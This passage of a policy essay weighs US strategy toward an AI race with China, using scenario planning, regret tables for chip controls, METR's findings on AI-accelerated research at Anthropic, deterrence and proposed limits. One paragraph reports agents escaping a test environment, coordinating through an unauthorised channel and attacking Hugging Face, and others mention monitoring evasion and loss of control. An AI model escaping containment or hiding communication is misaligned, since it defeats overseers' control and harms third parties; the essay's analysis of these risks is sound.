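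Some participants also stand to benefit from a particular answer about China. In January 2025, Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that companies have used the story of a race with China to win military contracts and avoid regulation, and that the story may misrepresent China's priorities.

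### Testing plans against many futures

Eight worlds are few enough to discuss in a meeting, but they leave out a lot. Robust decision making uses a computer to test policies against hundreds or thousands of futures. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) begins with four lists: the actions a government could take, the uncertainties it can't control, the ways actions might lead to results, and the measures of success. People who disagree about values can each supply their own measure.

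The computer runs each policy through every future, and analysts look for the conditions that the failures have in common. They revise the policy to deal with those conditions and run it again. They stop when they find a policy that performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives across most of the futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

A water agency in southern California tried this in 2007. Its existing plan took no account of climate change, so RAND tested the plan against 200 possible futures with different climates, costs and rates of progress on recycling. In about 120 of them, the plan cost at least 20 percent more than expected, including the cost of shortages, which the agency counted as failure.

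High costs came from a combination of three of the six uncertainties RAND tested: at least 10 percent less rain, at least 3 percent less of that rain reaching the aquifers, and a larger than expected effect of climate change on imported water. The other three mattered little. The agency then considered keeping the same early investments but checking supply and demand every five years and acting if the gap grew too large. This change alone cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version with some extra recycling and water storage, which had 25 failures.

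The method can also show that a forecast depends on one doubtful assumption. In 2007 Congress was deciding whether to renew federal insurance against terrorism. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office expected the programme to cost taxpayers money, because they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied this assumption and 16 others over thousands of runs, and found that the programme would save taxpayers money under almost any other assumption about compensation. Congress renewed the programme.

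Researchers have barely begun to apply the method to AI. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, says its author knew of nobody using such computer models for AI governance. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies the reasoning to companies' safety plans but runs no simulations. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) compares safeguards by surveying 24 experts.

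One obstacle is that nobody has a well-tested model of how chip sales affect military power. Hydrologists, by contrast, can check their models of rain and aquifers against decades of records. Without a comparable model, a thousand simulated futures could all rest on the same guess.

### Two chip policies

This example uses invented numbers to show how the choice works. Suppose Washington can either ban all sales and rental of advanced chips to Chinese companies or license sales of older chips. China is racing in all four worlds below. Each score, from 0 to 100, measures how well the United States does. Regret is the difference between a policy's score and the best score available in that world.

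| World | Ban | Licensed sales | Regret of ban | Regret of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, hard to copy | 90 | 40 | 0 | 50 |
| Superintelligence, easy to copy | 40 | 35 | 0 | 5 |
| Levels off, hard to copy | 65 | 60 | 0 | 5 |
| Levels off, easy to copy | 45 | 75 | 30 | 0 |

The ban does much better if a small lead could be decisive. Sales do better if AI progress levels off and China would catch up anyway, because American firms at least earn money and keep their customers.

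Suppose one official gives the four worlds probabilities of 40, 20, 20 and 20 percent, in the order of the table. The ban's expected score is 0.4 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.2 × 65 + 0.2 × 45 = 66, against 50 for sales. A colleague who gives them 10, 20, 20 and 50 percent gets 52.5 for the ban and 60.5 for sales. If the middle two worlds stay at 20 percent each, the ban scores higher only if the chance of superintelligence that is hard to copy is above 20 percent. The two officials can look for evidence on whether it is, instead of arguing about AI in general.

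If they can't agree, they can use minimax regret, a rule that needs no probabilities and selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regret is 30 for the ban and 50 for sales, so the rule favours the ban. Climate researchers use the same rule. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) ranks policies by their largest regret across 100 model structures.

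A simpler rule is to choose the policy whose worst score is better. This rule also favours the ban, by 40 to 35, but only because of a world in which the two policies hardly differ. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) says that decisions made this way are often too conservative.

A weakness of minimax regret is that one extreme score can determine the choice. If smuggling lets so many chips through that the ban scores only 65 in the first world instead of 90, the largest regret of sales drops to 25, below the ban's 30, and the rule favours sales. The choice flips when the ban's score there falls below 70. Officials who avoid arguing about probabilities may therefore end up arguing about scores, especially the ban's, because chip controls have leaked before.

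An analyst using robust decision making would look for a better policy. Washington could refuse to sell the chips but let Chinese companies rent them in American data centres, and cut off access if superintelligence began to look close. Say this policy scores 75, 35, 60 and 65. Its largest regret is only 15. Its expected score is 62 for the first official and 59 for the second, only a few points below each official's favourite policy.

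However, the score of 75 depends on Washington noticing in time. If it acts so late that the score falls below 60, the largest regret exceeds 30 and the ban is again the better choice under this rule.

### Signposts, hedges and ways back

A signpost is an observation that officials decide in advance will make them reconsider their choice. Sullivan and Feldman suggest that intelligence agencies watch the pace of progress at the frontier, how quickly others reproduce new capabilities, and changes in Chinese investment. Some AI companies already use signposts. Mengesha points to Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" risk categories and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels, all of which require stronger safeguards when a model gains certain dangerous capabilities.

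A signpost may appear too late. METR dated the acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss to February 2026, but OpenAI didn't publish the figures until November. An official who relied on public data would have learned about it nine months late, which is about as long as the American lead over China. Early government access to unreleased models could shorten the delay. Watching China is harder, because a government that is racing may hide it. China could also exaggerate its efforts, as Sullivan and Feldman note, by releasing an occasional large model to push Washington into spending more on the frontier.

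Hedging means giving something up now to reduce the loss if the expected future doesn't arrive. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience and risk management should be core parts of a national AI strategy. Better protection for hospital computers, for example, is useful whether an attacker uses an American model or a Chinese copy. It would still be useful if AI stopped improving tomorrow, because existing models can find security flaws.

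Officials can also prefer commitments they can take back. The main advantage of rental in the example is that an American data centre can cut off a Chinese customer within a day, whereas nobody can recall a chip that has reached Shenzhen. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) describes a climate policy with a "safety valve" that keeps emissions cuts from becoming too expensive. A chip rule could similarly limit rented computing power and tighten that limit automatically when Chinese models come within a set number of months of American ones.

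But a decision that is easy to repeal may still have permanent effects. The United States could quickly lift a ban on chip sales to China, but a Chinese company that had rebuilt its software for Huawei's chips might not return to American ones.

### Who chooses the worlds?

The most serious objection is that analysts bring in their own assumptions when they choose the questions. *The future of AI*, a European set of five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, asks whether progress is fast or gradual and whether development is concentrated in one dominant actor or spread among many. It doesn't include whether China is racing among its main questions. In one of its endings, AI never reaches general intelligence, but hackers remove the safeguards from a freely available model and cause a wave of ransomware attacks. Sullivan and Feldman built their table around competition with China,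 so it puts a future like this among the less dangerous worlds.

They accept that other questions matter and that each answer could be a matter of degree. If superintelligence came within reach, they would ask whether it is beneficial or dangerous instead of whether it is possible. Robust decision making addresses the objection differently, by using a computer to find which conditions cause failure. In the water study, analysts started with six uncertainties and found that three mattered. This helps, but people still have to write the first list, and the computer can't find a danger that nobody put into the model. In 2003, Lempert and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by asking a group to imagine surprises that broke with current trends, then testing their policies against those surprises too.

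Scenarios also go out of date. In the Centre for Future Generations' "Plateau" scenario, AI progress stalls in 2026 for lack of data and investment. Neither shortage has occurred, so a government that gave this scenario a fifth of its attention last year should give it less now.

### Can a government hedge and still get anything done?

A government that prepares for everything may do all of it badly. Sebastian Mallaby's *The AI Trilemma* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) argues that Washington's goals of staying ahead of China, calming an anxious public and keeping innovation going partly conflict, and that its piecemeal fixes won't be enough. A half-measure such as a poorly enforced chip ban could be worse than either a strict ban or none, because it might encourage China to build its own chip industry while still letting it train good models on smuggled chips. In the example, such a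 policy would score low in every row.

Officials should test a hedge like any other policy and drop it if it does badly. Renting chips passes this test with the scores above, but it would fail if renting gave China nearly everything it wanted from buying.

Politics may be the harder problem, since the best plans in these studies all require someone to change course on time. Mengesha expects companies to resist fixed triggers, because triggers expose awkward trade-offs and limit managers' discretion. Monitoring also needs funding every year, and without that funding an early-warning system is reduced to occasional checks. A trigger set too low causes false alarms, which create pressure to relax the rules.

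As a remedy, Mengesha proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file "if-then" plans for particular emergencies. They might also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act. Ignoring a signpost would then be more embarrassing and expensive, though a government that runs the registry could still ignore its own signposts.

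American chip policy has changed quickly, from the abandoned diffusion rule to the H200 licences and the remote-access rule. But officials did not say in advance what evidence would lead them to change any of these policies, and they dropped the diffusion rule after a change of president. The main difficulty is that governments revise policy for reasons unrelated to what they have learned about AI. Frequent changes also give customers such as Tencent a reason to look for a more reliable supplier.

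### Do scenario exercises improve decisions?

Most of the success stories come from people who sell or promote the methods. RAND reports that its terrorism insurance study contributed significantly to the debate in Congress, but Congress might have renewed the programme anyway. Nobody can rerun the California water plan without the analysis to see what difference it made.

In an experiment reported in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), Min Gong, Robert Lempert and colleagues asked people to recommend a plan for managing a fishery, giving some of them scenarios and others forecasts. Those with scenarios more often chose plans that did well across the whole range of uncertainty, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst cases. So scenarios can shift people's choices in the direction their designers want. Whether those choices would leave real fisheries better off depends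 on how often the worst cases happen.

Scenarios can also make people's judgement worse. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes asking experts to work through detailed scenarios for Canada's future, including the possible separation of Quebec. Imagining each scenario made it easier to believe, and the experts gave the possible outcomes probabilities that added up to well over 100 percent. The effect was strongest among open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters. Officials who imagine Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds should at least check that the probabilities they assign to them add up to 100 percent.

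## Would much more capable AI make state choices matter more or less?

Signposts and hedges help only if officials have time to notice a change and respond. Some researchers expect AI to start improving itself so fast that governments would have only a few months to act, with effects that could last for decades. A few state decisions would then matter more than any made so far. But at that speed, companies or AI systems that nobody controls could end up making those decisions instead.

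### How a lead of months could last

In recursive self-improvement, each better model speeds up the research that produces the next one. The first country to reach this stage could pull away from its rivals and turn its lead into military power before they caught up. In that case, earlier choices about chips, energy and security would have decided the balance of power for a generation by determining who started a few months ahead.

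Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly research gets harder, since researchers usually find the easy improvements first. As an invented example, suppose AI does all the research, the first doubling of its ability takes 12 months, and each doubling also doubles the speed of research. The table shows how long each doubling takes if it needs 1.4, 2 or 3 times as much research as the one before.

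| | 1.4 times | Twice | Three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.4 | 12 | 18 |
| Third | 5.9 | 12 | 27 |
| Fourth | 4.1 | 12 | 40.5 |

With a factor of 1.4, all the later doublings together would fit within 40 months, so ability would explode unless something else, such as chips, ran out. With a factor of three, progress would slow down even with AI doing all the work.

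The leader must also stay ahead. Suppose a rival follows the 1.4 path six months behind. When the leader finishes its first doubling, the rival is about half a doubling behind. By month 38 the rival is still six months behind, but the gap is nearly four doublings, which makes the leader's AI about 15 times as capable. Once the leader's progress slows, the rival catches up. To keep its lead, the leader would have to use the short time when the gap is large to stop its rival, perhaps by disabling the rival's data centres or its nuclear weapons.

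Nobody knows if advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes fears that it could. James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts, even by a superintelligence.

Finally, the government has to control the AI that gives its country the lead. That requires the company to obey the government and the AI to obey the company.

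### What METR found at Anthropic

There is now some evidence that the loop has started. A small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is a poor guide to messier work.

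METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI, mostly to its use as an assistant to human researchers. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI.

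It may seem odd that people who are 12 times as productive make progress only twice as fast. They may be exaggerating, and METR calls such reports hard to interpret. But AI may also speed up only part of the work. If it makes a share s of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the overall speed-up is:

1 / (1 − s + s/12)

This equals two when s is 55 percent. Even if AI did that 55 percent instantly, the overall speed-up would be only 2.2. A reader discussing an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR made the same point about programming. If other tasks take half of researchers' time and nothing can replace those tasks, faster coding can at most double output.

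The loop can therefore speed up much further only if AI takes over the rest of the work. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude has led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development since August and takes some part in more than 90 percent, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates Anthropic's figures to near-full automation by the end of 2027. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as it got more data.

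Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk showing others how to go faster. If he is right, a rival could catch up quickly by stealing the full report.

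### Anthropic's threshold

On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company's safety policy treats the threshold as met when one year brings as much progress as two would have brought at the old rate, automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of that doubling, and the trend looks likely to accelerate further.

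The policy applies if Anthropic observes or expects such a doubling. The company based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was only about that model. But Anthropic didn't tell investors which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

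Anthropic may have crossed its threshold earlier. Its August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, but METR calculated a figure just under that, 1.97, from the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from its models was low at that time. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed it.

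Anthropic also admitted to investors that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it happened. This seriously weakens the idea that governments will make a few decisive choices at the right moment, because officials could miss that moment even more easily than the company.

### Doubts about a decisive lead

Forecasters disagree about whether the loop will take off soon. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it advanced so fast in mathematics.

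Ege Erdil, who helped write the Mechanize essay on the inevitability of AI, is more cautious about the date. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on 27 November, he gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. The difference matters a great deal to an investor but less to a government, because a one-in-five chance within about two years is large enough for a government to plan for.

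Success in mathematics may not carry over to AI research, where testing an idea can take weeks on thousands of chips. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) that good ideas get harder to find as a field advances, which is the case shown in the right-hand column of the table. But forecasters close to the field have recently been too cautious. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 15 to 30 percent this year.

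Even a huge acceleration in research might not help an army much at first. As Rendall and colleagues acknowledge, new ideas still have to go through procurement and production. If a model designed a better missile in an afternoon, a factory would still have to build it. Software is the exception, since a state could use a new way of breaking into computers the same day.

The lead could also belong to someone other than the state. Washington could switch off a model that runs on servers in its territory, as it did with Fable, but it would have less time to decide and would depend on the company that built the model to explain what it could do. AI systems may not stay under the company's control either. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through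 an unauthorised channel and about 700 had joined the attack, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Those agents were far from superintelligent. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50 percent or higher.

If the loop does take off, governments may therefore have the most influence before it does. Once AI does most of its own development, it may be too late for them to choose whether to race.

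### A national project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Such a project could pool the country's chips, guard secrets better than companies do and end the race between American laboratories. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the same year that a healthy American lead would leave time to make the technology safe. But a lead of six to nine months would let the United States pause for at most that long before China caught up.

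Rendall and colleagues think racing to superintelligence carries three dangers. The United States might lose. China might start a war to avoid losing, especially if it could see that American AI was improving itself. And whichever country won might lose control of the AI, because a race takes time and money away from safety research. They add that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would let the United States reach superintelligence first and then accept American terms. A monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator at home.

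They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, at least in public. If it isn't, an American crash programme meant to win such a race could start one. This is a strong objection to starting a programme now, but it would be much weaker if intelligence agencies found a secret Chinese programme.

### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction. Each great power would threaten to disable any rival project that came close to giving its owner dominance. A state might first hack the training run and, if that failed, bomb the data centre. No state would need to trust a rival's promises, and a country that was behind would have an alternative to all-out war.

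Large data centres are vulnerable to attack. Ukrainian drones put all three of Yandex's supercomputers out of action within days, but Russia and Ukraine were already at war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless, and it is unclear whether hacking alone would work. They think a government might still take the risk if the alternative were permanent defeat, as President Kennedy risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba.

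Deterrence also requires both sides to be able to tell when a line has been crossed. A missile launch is obvious, but Anthropic and METR disagreed about whether one company had doubled its pace of research, even though both had the data. A government relying on satellite pictures and spies could bomb a data centre over a false alarm or miss a real intelligence explosion. The threat of attack looks most useful against a national project that has been openly declared, which gives governments another reason not to declare their projects.

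### A legal ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal AI department. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, as Reason magazine reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

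A ban would apply to every American developer at once, so no company would lose customers to a less careful domestic rival. It could also delay the frontier by more time than Chinese developers are currently behind American ones.

Such a law is difficult to draft, though. The main complaint about the broad version, given in the title of Reason's article, is that its definitions would cover existing systems. The narrower version has a similar problem. If it forbids AI from helping to build better AI, Anthropic would have to change more than 90 percent of its research work. If it forbids AI only from leading that work, someone has to decide where helping ends and leading begins. And unless Beijing passed a similar law, Chinese developers would eventually build what the law forbids. Rendall and colleagues warn that better algorithms may in the long run let people build superintelligence on widely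 available hardware, which would weaken even an international ban.

### Can the companies pace themselves?

The companies have begun to propose their own limits. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for frontier developers to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month to work on safety and security. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*.

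In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed two principles. Developers should agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and raise those limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. They should also have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit, starting with proof that people can still monitor the models. OpenAI wants to set the limits mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests.

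Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed OpenAI's data but thought a limit based on pretraining loss could stop the wrong models, because that measure misses the gains from reinforcement learning. According to figures in IT之家, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 on Anthropic's capabilities index, 12 points below o3. A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure and would rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores.

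He would combine checks, including capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and external auditors working inside the companies. He also suggested companies wait a while before using a new frontier model to develop its successor. That would slow the feedback loop directly, which a limit on perplexity might not. OpenAI also wants more than one measure, so the two companies disagree mostly about how much weight to give perplexity.

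Neither proposal yet has a way to make anyone comply. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that OpenAI's original 22 November version didn't specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. The companies also train and test their models on different data, so they would first need a common test.

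Past promises are not encouraging. Anthropic once pledged to stop training if its models' abilities far outstripped its safety research, then dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, on the blog thezvi, adds that to set an example for rivals, Anthropic has to stay near the front, which encourages them to race as well.

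A few American companies could probably keep a voluntary limit for some months, since several have already paused at some cost. A longer limit would need governments, because competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and companies outside the agreement, in the United States or China, could overtake those in it. The companies seem to know they would need governments. On the day OpenAI published its principles, Amodei called for legislation requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight of advanced AI.
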